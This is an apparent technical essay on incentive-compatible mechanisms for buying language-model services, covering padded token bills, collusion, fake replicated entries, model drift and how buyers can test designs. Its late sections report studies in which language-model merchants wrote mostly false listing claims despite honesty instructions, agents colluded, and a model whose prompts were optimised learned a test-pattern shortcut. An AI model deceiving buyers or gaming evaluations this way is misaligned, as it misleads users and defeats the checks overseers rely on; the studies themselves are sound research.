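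The winner in the example can deliver an honest gain of 85 cents but needs to deliver only 75. It could run its best model and report 15,000 tokens instead of 5,000. The user would then pay 15 cents for an answer worth 90, and the winner would keep 10 cents per query.

The paper's second assumption implies that padding the bill is at least as profitable as using a cheaper model, because the user loses at least as much from a cheaper model as the provider saves. The formula that Cao and colleagues print for the winner's strategy obscures this because it appears to include the cost of computing the padded tokens, although their definition of profit counts only the cost of tokens the provider actually generates. The same proof works with the corrected formula.

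The second-score auction would also give a payment of 15 cents, which is the winner's quality minus the runner-up's score. Unlike the auction, which sets this price openly, this mechanism reaches it through false token counts.

That leaves the trial. The two rewards together pay a provider twice the user's gain from its trial, plus four times the largest possible bill for each trial query. Adding the provider's profit during the trial gives, per trial query:

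(value − bill) + (value − cost) + 4 × largest bill

The first term is the user's gain and the second is the total surplus. Padding a trial bill by 1 cent earns the provider 1 cent immediately but reduces its reward by 2 cents. Under the two assumptions, spending less on computing lowers both terms. Honest service in the trial is therefore best for the provider whatever the other providers do. It also gives the provider its best chance of winning, without raising the target it would have to meet, which depends only on its rivals.

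### Why the strategy is only approximately dominant

A winner can earn more than it would under the intended strategy by using up the tolerance. Cao and colleagues bound this gain by comparing the intended strategy with an ideal one that delivers the target minus the full tolerance and is never caught. The first assumption implies that a small increase in spending would make up the shortfall, so the ideal strategy can't earn much more per query. Over all *T* queries, the extra profit is at most of order *T*^(1−*ε*) × log *T*. This grows more slowly than *T*, so the average extra profit per query approaches zero as *T* increases.

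The gain from using the whole tolerance is still large at a million queries. In the example, the intended strategy earns the winner about $89,000 in the main phase, and using the whole tolerance would earn it up to $97,000 more. I expect a profit-seeking winner to aim just above the cutoff instead of at the target.

The tolerance also solves a problem when the best two providers are nearly equal. If both are lucky in the trial, the target can slightly exceed the winner's honest service. According to the printed proof, such a winner should cheat as much as possible from the start. The user would then have to end the main phase almost at once. But luck would typically move a trial average by less than a cent, and the tolerance is 11 cents. The winner would earn far more by staying within the tolerance, so the user would still get most of what the mechanism promises.

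### What the guarantee is worth

If every provider follows the intended strategy, the user gets at least the second-best utility minus a loss of order:

*T*^(1−*ε*) × log *T* + *T*^(2*ε*)

The first term allows for errors in measuring the providers and for the tolerance. The second is the loss from the trial and reward phases. A larger *ε* reduces the first term and increases the second. Apart from the logarithm, the two terms grow at the same rate when 1 − *ε* = 2*ε*, so *ε* = 1/3. Both are then of order *T*^(2/3), the best rate this mechanism can achieve.

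The constants matter more than the rate for any realistic number of queries. The table shows the example with *ε* = 0.3, assuming that answers in the reward phases are worthless.

| | 1 million queries | 100 million queries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trial queries per provider | 3,981 | 63,096 |
| Share of queries in the main phase | 89% | 98% |
| Tolerance per query | 10.9¢ | 3.6¢ |
| User's average gain if the winner meets the target | 64¢ | 73¢ |
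| User's average gain if the winner uses the whole tolerance | 54¢ | 70¢ |

With a million queries, the user gets slightly less than 65 cents per query, the value of honest service from the worst of the three providers. That is still much better than trusting a provider that does its worst, which would cost the user 38 cents per query. But only a very large buyer, or a platform that pools many users' queries, would get close to the second-best provider's 75 cents.

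At this scale, choosing *ε* = 1/3 would lower the user's average gain from 64 cents to 47, because each trial would take 10,000 queries and the rewards would grow in proportion. The tolerance would shrink to about 7 cents, but that isn't enough to compensate. In this example, *ε* = 0.3 is better until the number of queries reaches the trillions.

The printed proof of the guarantee appears to add the payments in the reward phases to the user's utility instead of subtracting them. In the example, this would overstate the user's total by about $72,000. Correcting the sign does not change the order of the bound, because each payment is at most 38 cents and the number of reward queries grows only as *T*^(2*ε*).

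### When tokens are cheap

The reward phases get longer when tokens are cheap compared with the value of an answer. The second reward depends mainly on the value the provider delivered in the trial, but the user pays it in queries, each of which earns the provider at most the price of the longest answer. If that price falls, the provider needs more queries to collect the same amount.

At $10 per million tokens, the two reward phases take about 95,000 queries. If all three providers charged $1 instead, these phases would take about 547,000, and the main phase would shrink from 890,000 queries to 419,000. Below about 56 cents, the trials and rewards would need more than a million queries, so the user couldn't run the mechanism.

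The rewards cost the user a modest amount, about $36,000 at the higher price and $21,000 at the lower one. The main expense is the queries that return nothing useful. If the user paid the same rewards in cash, providers would have the same incentives and those queries could go to the main phase. This would be worth about $71,000 to the user at $10 per million tokens, and several times as much at $1. Cao and colleagues don't consider cash rewards, but I think a buyer who can pay them should.

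### Why no mechanism can promise more

Braverman and colleagues proved that no mechanism with dominant strategies can guarantee the user any fixed share, however small, of the difference between the best provider and the second-best. Cao and colleagues extended the proof to approximately dominant strategies.

The argument relies on a very good provider being able to imitate a slightly worse one. Suppose the second-best provider's service is always worth 50 cents per query, while the best provider's could be worth 62.5 cents, 75 cents, 87.5 cents or $1, and the user doesn't know which. The user wants a guarantee of half the difference between the two providers' values.

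At 62.5 cents, the best provider adds 12.5 cents to each query it handles. The user needs to gain 6.25 cents on average, so it has to give this provider at least half the queries, even if the second-best provider serves the rest honestly.

If the best provider is worth 75 cents per query, it could pretend to be worth 62.5. It would get at least half the queries, deliver what a 62.5-cent provider would, and keep the other 12.5 cents on each, which averages at least 6.25 cents over all the user's queries. The mechanism has to let it keep at least that much for behaving as intended. The user also needs an average gain of 12.5 cents, so the provider has to create at least 18.75 cents of extra value per query on average. It adds 25 cents to each query it handles, so it needs at least 75% of them.

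The same reasoning applies at each further step:

| Value of the best provider's service | Gain the user requires | Profit the provider must keep | Smallest share of queries it needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 62.5¢ | 6.25¢ | 0¢ | 50% |
| 75¢ | 12.5¢ | 6.25¢ | 75% |
| 87.5¢ | 18.75¢ | 15.6¢ | 92% |
| $1 | 25¢ | 27.1¢ | 104% |

The last row is impossible, so no mechanism can keep the promise in all four cases.

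For a guaranteed share *ξ* of the difference, the best provider at step *j* needs at least this share of the queries:

*ξ* × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*j*)

The sum in brackets grows without limit with more steps, so it eventually exceeds 1/*ξ*. A promise of half the difference fails after four steps. A promise of a tenth fails after 12,367 steps, which means the possible providers differ by tiny amounts. When strategies are only approximately dominant, a provider might ignore a very small gain from imitation, so Cao and colleagues allow for a small error at each step and use more steps.

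The result concerns guarantees that hold in every possible market. A user who knows roughly what the best provider can do might gain on average by setting a higher target, but would risk setting it too high and losing that provider.

### The simulation

Cao and colleagues tested the mechanism with three simulated providers, each of which could choose among three real models:

| | Most expensive model, which sets the price | Other models |
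| --- | --- | --- |
| Provider 1 | GPT-5 at high reasoning effort | DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 at medium effort |
| Provider 2 | o3-mini | o1-mini, DeepSeek-R1 |
| Provider 3 | Claude 4 | o1-mini, DeepSeek-R1 |

The queries were maximum-flow problems, which involve finding how much can pass through a network whose links have limited capacity. They came from NLGraph, a benchmark of graph problems written in ordinary language. Answers could earn partial credit, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers collected 2,000 results from each model and drew from them repeatedly to simulate a million queries, with *ε* = 0.3. Provider 1 had the best model for this task.

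Each provider could follow one of six strategies:

- the intended one;
- the intended one, but with honest token counts;
- complete honesty;
- an honest trial, then the cheapest model;
- an honest trial, then the largest possible bills;
- the cheapest model and the largest possible bills throughout.

This gave 216 combinations. Averaged over its rivals' choices, Provider 1 earned the most with the intended strategy. It earned less when it substituted models but reported tokens honestly, which fits the earlier point that padding is the better way for a winner to take its profit. (The paper calls this variant both "ours-honest-length" and "ours-honest-token".) When Provider 1 followed the intended strategy, neither rival could earn much with any of the six strategies.

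The user's utility from Provider 1 was about 611,000 under the intended strategy and 808,000 when Provider 1 was completely honest. Provider 1 handled the same average number of queries in both cases, so the loss of about 24% came from lower utility per query. Some of that loss comes from averaging the results over 36 combinations of rivals' strategies. In 11 of them, at least one rival behaved as badly as possible even in the trial, which can lower the target that Provider 1 has to meet.

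In a second test, all three providers followed the intended strategy while the number of queries rose from one million to two million. The user's utility grew linearly and stayed close to the second-best level.

The simulation supports the mechanism's logic, but it doesn't show that the intended strategy is dominant. A dominant strategy has to be best against every combination of rivals' strategies, and the main results are averages. More importantly, none of the six strategies has the provider deliberately use up the tolerance, the most tempting deviation in the example above.

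The theory also assumes that spending and token counts can take any value, while real providers choose among a few models. Cao and colleagues checked that their two assumptions, adapted to this limited choice, held in the simulation.

Providers also have to know in advance how well their models will do on the user's task. For their own mechanism, Braverman and colleagues suggest an initial period of *T*^(2/3) queries in which providers can learn this and the user expects nothing in return. With a million queries in total, this period would last 10,000 queries.

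Cao and colleagues also assume that providers don't collude and that the user follows its own rules.

### Paying bonuses and dropping weak providers early

A provider knows how long a fixed trial will last and can withhold value throughout without shortening it, so the reward for honesty has to grow with the trial's length. *Strategic Multi-Armed Bandit Problems Under Debt-Free Reporting* (Ben Yahmed, Calauzènes and Perchet, 2025) reduces the reward needed by ending the trial sooner for a provider that withholds value.

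Their model is closer to that of Braverman and colleagues, with the added restriction that a provider can't pass on more than it produced on that query. This is a form of limited liability, and it also means that a provider can hide a success but can't invent one. Their mechanism works like this:

1. The user tries all the providers in turn and tracks the average value that each passes on.
2. It drops a provider once the evidence is strong that another is better.
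3. When only one provider is left, it gets the remaining queries. The user stops using it, and cancels its bonus, if its average falls clearly below the runner-up's.
4. At the end, the user pays every provider a cash bonus. The winner gets back the difference between what it passed on and what the runner-up's average would have given. Every other provider gets a bonus that is larger the closer its average was to the best one.

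In the earlier example, the two providers have values of 1 and 0.8. With a million queries and no randomness in the results, if the second provider passes on everything, the user drops it after about 2,763 queries and pays it a bonus of about 1,105. If it instead keeps 0.2 on each query, it appears to be worth only 0.6, so the user drops it after about 691 queries. It has kept 138 by then, but its bonus falls to about 553, so its total profit is 691 instead of 1,105.

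Passing on everything is a dominant strategy at every point in the process, whatever has happened before. The first provider passes on 1 per query and gets about 0.2 back at the end, so the user keeps about 0.8. The winner must wait until the end for all its profit, close to 200,000 here, and trust the user to pay it.

Ben Yahmed and colleagues measure regret against the second-best provider's average and count the bonuses as a cost. They show that regret is of order log *T* divided by the differences between providers, and at worst of order √(*K* × *T* × log *T*). Under the same restriction on what providers can pass on, the mechanism of Braverman and colleagues has regret of order *T*^(2/3). The improvement comes from dropping providers early. Paying cash instead of extra queries doesn't change the rate, although it would have saved the user much money in the example based on the model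 of Cao and colleagues.

The user's regret also stays of the same order if providers are slightly dishonest, as long as none withholds more than a small total amount.

The bonus formula works poorly when two providers are nearly equal, as they may well be if both run the same open-weight model. The losing provider's bonus is 16 × log *T* divided by the measured difference between its average and the winner's. With a million queries and a difference of 0.001, the bonus is about 221,000, more than a quarter of what the user gets from all the answers. If the averages are equal, the formula gives no finite bonus.

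The proof of the worst-case limit treats nearly equal providers as costing the user very little, but it doesn't seem to count this bonus. A real buyer would have to cap the bonus. The published proof of honesty doesn't cover a cap, so the buyer would need to check that providers still wouldn't gain by withholding value.

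## How a design fails, and how to test it before relying on it

Cao and colleagues prove their guarantee under assumptions that may not hold for a real buyer. The buyer can rarely tell from the bill that an assumption has failed, so they need to know what else to look for.

### When the runner-up loses on purpose

Suppose three providers, if honest, would give the user a net gain of 80, 70 and 40 cents per query after paying the bill. The winner has to match the user's gain in the runner-up's trial, so the user should get about 70 cents. But if the runner-up pads its trial bills until the user gains only 40 cents, the winner has to deliver only 40 cents.

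With a million queries and the same prices and limits as in the earlier example, this padding costs the runner-up about $1,200, because it loses more in rewards than it gains from the padding. The winner can then raise its average bill from 15 cents to the maximum of 38, which earns it about $200,000 more at the user's expense. A bribe of $2,000 would leave both providers better off. Honest service in the trial is still each provider's best choice when it acts alone, but that doesn't protect the user from collusion. The winner can check that the runner-up kept its side of the deal, because the user tells the winner what target to meet.

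Rontogiannis and colleagues acknowledge that their second-price platform may also be open to collusion, as Vickrey's auction is.

It is a warning sign if a provider does much worse in the trial than on the user's earlier work or on public benchmarks. The provider may just have been overloaded that week. To find out, the user can buy 1,000 more answers through an ordinary customer account, which costs $50 at 5 cents each.

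Recruiting more independent providers helps, because the target can't fall below what the best honest outsider delivers. As with market sharing, the user can also set a minimum with her own copy of an open-weight model. If it would give her 60 cents per query, she can refuse any target below 60. That cuts the winner's gain from collusion to about $90,000, but she has to run and test the model. She should also keep the trial scores private, since Braverman and colleagues note that collusion is generally easier when providers can see each other's results.

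### Paying a provider to report collusion

In *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2017) try to turn colluding providers against each other. A client gives the same computation to two cloud companies and pays both if their results match. If the results differ, a trusted third party repeats the computation. A company that returned a wrong result loses its deposit, which pays the third party's fee and a bonus to the honest company.

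Suppose the client pays each cloud $5 for a task that costs $3 to compute, and the third party charges $11. The deposit has to exceed the cost of the task plus that fee, so let it be $15.

| What the clouds do | Cloud A's profit | Cloud B's profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both compute the result | $2 | $2 |
| Both return the same invented result | $5 | $5 |
| A returns the invented result, B computes | −$15 | $6 |
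| Both return the invented result under a binding agreement, with a $1 bribe to B | $4 | $6 |
| The same, but B has told the client | −$16 | $7 |

If the clouds can only exchange promises, B does better by betraying A ($6) than by colluding ($5), so A has no reason to trust B. But the clouds can make collusion their best choice by signing a secret contract of their own, in which each puts up a further deposit of more than $20 and loses it if it breaks the agreement.

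The client responds by offering immunity to the first cloud that reports the agreement. B waits for A to sign the secret contract, tells the client, and only then signs it. B returns the invented result as agreed and privately gives the client the correct one. The third party finds that both clouds cheated, and both lose their deposits. The client then pays B $24, which covers its lost deposit and leaves it better off than if it had kept quiet. Since A can foresee this, it never proposes the agreement. If it did, the client would still spend only $5 overall, because the two lost deposits cover the rest.

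These contracts need a task with one right answer that is hard to guess. Honest copies of the same language model often word their answers differently, so the client would have to call in the third party even when nobody had cheated. The contracts might suit extracting test results from a medical record, but not summarising it. They also require the client to pay for every task twice. Running each contract on the Ethereum blockchain cost less than $1 in 2017, which is trivial for a large batch but not for a 5-cent answer. A cloud with 10,000 such tasks open at once would have $150,000 tied up in deposits. Dong and colleagues analyse a single deal, so they don't consider whether A could punish B the next time they meet.

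The contracts don't directly solve the bad-trial problem, because a third party can prove that a computation is wrong but can't easily prove that a provider could have done better. The user would need evidence of the agreement, and a runner-up promised half of the $200,000 would want more than $100,000 to provide it.

*Breaking the Secret* (2026) tests deposits and protected reporting on groups of language-model agents. The mechanism failed completely without deposits. When informers had no cryptographic protection, the agents expected retaliation and stayed silent. Larger deposits reduced collusion for all three models tested, but some needed much larger deposits than others.

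### One owner behind several names

If one company owns both the 80-cent and the 70-cent provider, it can lower the target without paying a bribe, and it has no partner who could inform on it. Registering an extra name is worthwhile even if that name has no chance of winning, because every name in the trial earns rewards. In the example, a name that honestly delivers 40 cents per query collects about $9,200.

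Learning rules can make this worse. Shin, Lee and Ok (2021), in *Multi-armed Bandit Algorithm against Strategic Replication*, studied UCB1, a standard bandit algorithm that sends every entry some queries until it has enough data on that entry. Three owners with one entry each get about a third of the early queries apiece, but if one of them registers eight copies, that owner's share rises to about 80%. Shin and colleagues prove that under UCB1 an owner always gains by adding another copy.

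Their remedy is for the algorithm to pick an owner based on the results of all that owner's entries, and then pick one of those entries. Extra copies now compete only with each other, so they bring their owner no more work. The user has to know who owns each entry, but doesn't have to recognise copies. *Replication-proof Bandit Mechanism Design with Bayesian Agents* (2023) found that this rule can fail when owners are themselves unsure how good their entries are. A rule that tests entries for a fixed period, includes a restart, and then commits to one entry works in that case.

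Users who choose from a public ranking face a related problem, because a developer can improve its chance of ranking first by entering several versions of its model. On Arena, a popular leaderboard, people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Luck affects the ranking because the models are close. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top model beat the one in 20th place only 58% of the time. If two developers have equally good models, each has a 50% chance of first place, but a developer that enters its model twice raises its chance to two thirds. Developers do enter many versions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) counted 27 Meta models in private testing on Arena in a single month before the release of Llama 4.

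Hays and colleagues propose that each developer rank its own entries. If a developer's second choice scores higher than its first in the votes, both get the lower of the two scores, so a copy that scores well by chance can't raise the developer's position. They prove that the remaining gain from entering copies shrinks as votes accumulate.

That doesn't deal with copies of other companies' models. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) added ten copies of a well-chosen rival to a set of 55 models, and one model rose from 19th place to fourth, though most gains were one to seven places. Adding copies works because a model's score depends on how often it beats the others, so a developer benefits from extra opponents that its model beats easily and its competitors don't. A user can avoid this by scoring each provider on her own tasks, without reference to who else has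 entered.

Several sellers of the same model can also benefit the user. If two independent companies resell a model worth 80 cents per query, the runner-up is as good as the winner, and the target rises from 70 cents to nearly 80. So the user should check whether providers share an owner when choosing between them, and whether they share a model when using one provider's answers to verify another's.

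Shared outages, simultaneous price changes and identical mistakes may reveal that two apparently separate providers use the same machines or model, but they don't prove common ownership. To check ownership, the user can search company registers and require each provider to declare its owners and post a deposit, which it forfeits if the declaration is false. Deposits discourage firms from creating throwaway names but also put off small honest firms.

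### When a model changes after the trial

A trial measures quality at the start, and Braverman and colleagues point out that their mechanism fails if quality changes later. Such changes are common. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports 37 suspected changes on 29 of 189 endpoints, which were checked hourly for more than four months. At that rate, a user with three providers would have about a 39% chance that at least one of them changed during a four-month contract. All but three of the suspected changes were on open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same.

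A running average is slow to reveal a drop in quality. Suppose the winner's answers are worth the required 70 cents each, on average, for 500,000 queries and then become worthless to the user. The mechanism's check would take about 92,000 more queries to detect the change. If the user averaged only the latest 3,981 answers and kept the same tolerance, she would detect it after about 620. A run of unusually hard documents could also cause the provider to fail this check, so she should send some of the same documents to another model before blaming the provider.

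Automatic monitoring is cheaper than grading answers. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that needs no access to the model's internals and costs about a thirtieth as much as alternatives. The researchers used it on 131 endpoints from 34 providers. It can show that a model has changed, but not whether the change is an improvement. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) therefore recommends a compatibility gate, a set of tests that a new version must pass before the user adopts it. This works best if the provider keeps the old version available during testing.

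Restarting with a new trial is expensive. The table shows the same million queries split into separate runs of the mechanism, each with its own trial and rewards.

| Number of runs | User's average gain if winners meet the target | User's average gain if winners use the whole tolerance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60¢ | 50¢ |
| 2 | 57¢ | 46¢ |
| 10 | 45¢ | 32¢ |

A second run costs the user 3 or 4 cents per query, which may be worth paying if models improve quickly. Ten runs are worthwhile only if relying on old results would cost her about 15 cents per query. It's usually better to monitor continuously and hold a new trial when something changes. Braverman and colleagues also warn that learning throughout the contract seems to give providers more opportunities to collude.

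The platform designed by Rontogiannis and colleagues keeps testing providers during use, at the user's expense. In their simulations, the best provider became the most used after about 10,000 queries on one benchmark and 30,000 on another. Ruling out a model whose accuracy was 3.7 percentage points too low took about 11,000 queries. But the researchers assume that quality is fixed. Once the platform has excluded a provider, it normally sends it no more queries, so the provider can't show that it has improved. To track changes in quality, a user has to discard old results and pay to repeat some of the testing.

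### When the user breaks its promises

The user also has good reason to cheat. Skipping the reward phases in the example would save it about $33,000 in bills for worthless answers and free about 88,000 queries, worth another $61,000 at 70 cents each. The user could also exaggerate the target. If it told the winner that the runner-up had delivered 79 cents instead of 70, it would gain about $80,000, and the winner could not check. Cao and colleagues add that a user might misstate the length of the trial.

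Providers that expect any of this have no reason to serve honestly in the trial. The user may see good providers decline to take part or do unexpectedly badly. The providers' own records would show missing payments, but not a false target.

If the rewards are in cash, the user can put the money in escrow, where an independent holder keeps it until the conditions for payment are met. Dong and colleagues use a blockchain program as the holder. If the client neither pays nor raises a dispute by the deadline, the program pays every cloud that delivered a result and returns that cloud's deposit. A client that disputes honest work has to pay the fee of the third party that resolves the dispute. Escrow would also help with mechanisms that make a provider wait until the end for its profit, but the user has to set aside the money at the start.

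Escrow doesn't prevent a false target. Publishing every trial score would prevent one, but it would also help providers collude. A neutral platform can instead run the trial and confirm the target without revealing each provider's score. The platform should charge a fixed fee, because a commission on spending would give it a reason to tolerate padded bills.

### When the seller is an AI agent

An AI agent may set a provider's prices or decide which model answers a query. The theory assumes that whoever makes these decisions maximizes profit. Two studies from July 2026 tested how language models respond to incentives.

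*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated markets in which 30 language-model merchants wrote product listings. The simulations used real product catalogues and four older models, including GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.3. Under competitive pressure, 63% to 80% of what the merchants added to their listings was false, even though they had instructions to be honest.

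The platform couldn't check the claims and saw only complaints, some of them mistaken. The researchers' penalty ignores complaint rates up to about 7.5%, then lowers a merchant's rating more steeply as complaints increase. It is harsher on highly rated merchants, whose false claims attract fewer complaints. Honest merchants kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91% under a strong penalty that counted every complaint.

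The penalty alone barely changed what the merchants wrote, but their behavior changed when a drop in rating also triggered a note telling the agent to reconsider whatever might have reduced its rating and sales. When the agents retained this lesson, the share of their additions that were false fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two open-weight models and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. A neutral note sent at the same times had almost no effect. Explaining the penalty in the agents' instructions didn't work well either. The agents talked about correcting themselves, but about half of their additions were still false.

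A user can't count on a seller to add such a note to its own agent. But a penalty that takes work away from bad sellers protects users even if those sellers never learn from it. A design for AI sellers should therefore move work to better sellers instead of relying only on sellers to change their behavior. The warning sign is a seller whose quality doesn't change after a penalty or a large change in pay. Yang and colleagues didn't test merchants that collude.

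In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) tested newer models on a choice closer to a provider's hidden action. An agent could either earn a reward for itself or pay to discover a hidden danger to another agent. Discovering the danger was always best for the pair, but it was profitable for the agent only if its share of the team's reward exceeded 35% plus the cost of looking. At a cost of 10%, the agent needed a share of more than 45%.

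Each model made 3,015 decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol, Nemotron-3 Ultra and Claude Opus 4.8 switched at close to the predicted share, with average errors of 1.3, 2.4 and 3 percentage points. But Opus 4.8 still paid to look in 46.3% of the decisions where looking lowered its own payoff, and Claude Fable 5 did so in 97.9%. Both had answered every question about the payoffs correctly, and their explanations sometimes gave the other agent's safety as the reason.

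That kind of behavior helps the user, but it can undermine a mechanism that relies on self-interest. Cao and colleagues' reward phases, for example, pay a provider by letting it bill for worthless answers. An agent that refused to bill for such answers would get nothing for behaving honestly in the trial, while a less scrupulous rival would collect thousands of dollars. Paying the reward in cash avoids this problem.

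Malenfant also used an automatic method to rewrite the agents' instructions to raise their scores. Team success for one model, Muse Spark 1.1, rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the share of cases in which the model paid to look fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The model had learned that the most attractive option was always the dangerous one. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed that pattern and to zero when he reversed it. An AI provider that optimises for a user's test could find a similar shortcut.

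### Testing a design

A buyer can look for many of these failures before signing a contract, starting by listing everything each party could do in each phase. A provider could use a cheaper model, pad its work, do badly in the trial on purpose, serve well only when someone is checking, fall as far short as any tolerance allows, or register under a second name. The list should also include ways the user could cheat.

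The buyer can then simulate every combination of provider strategies. Cao and colleagues' simulation is a useful template because it reuses stored results, so adding a strategy requires no new answers. Five providers with ten strategies each give 100,000 combinations, which is manageable if each simulation is quick.

For each combination, not just on average, the buyer should check whether any provider could earn more by switching strategy. It's just as important to add up the profits of each pair of providers. In the example at the start of this section, a search that considers one provider at a time finds that the runner-up loses $1,200 by spoiling its trial, so it detects no problem, while a search over pairs finds the $200,000.

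A fixed list of strategies will miss any that nobody thought of, so the buyer can also let a learning algorithm play the provider, as Sreenivas and Larson did. The algorithm needs the current phase as an input and an objective that counts later profits, or it can't discover a plan such as behaving well in the trial and cheating afterwards. It's also worth giving the rules to a capable language model and asking it to find a way to profit from them. Finding nothing in these searches is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the design is safe.

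Next, the buyer should repeat the simulations with different assumptions, such as providers that are almost equally good, a grader that makes more mistakes, a model that changes halfway through, or a tenth as many queries as expected. Malenfant's experiment is a reason to change the patterns in the test questions as well. The buyer should note which assumptions make the design worse than a simple alternative, such as running an open-weight model itself.

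The last step is a small trial with real providers. The buyer should add two endpoints of its own, one honest and one that secretly uses a cheaper model for a fifth of the work, to test whether its checks can distinguish them. In the hospital's case, that substitution lowers the share of acceptable summaries from 90% to 82%. Grading about 100 summaries gives an 80% chance of catching it, with a 5% chance of accusing an honest provider. If the substitution lowered the share by only one percentage point, the hospital would have to grade about 5,700 summaries.

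Providers may behave especially well in a small trial to win a larger contract. The buyer should therefore increase the volume in stages, run the same checks at each stage, and have another provider ready to take over.
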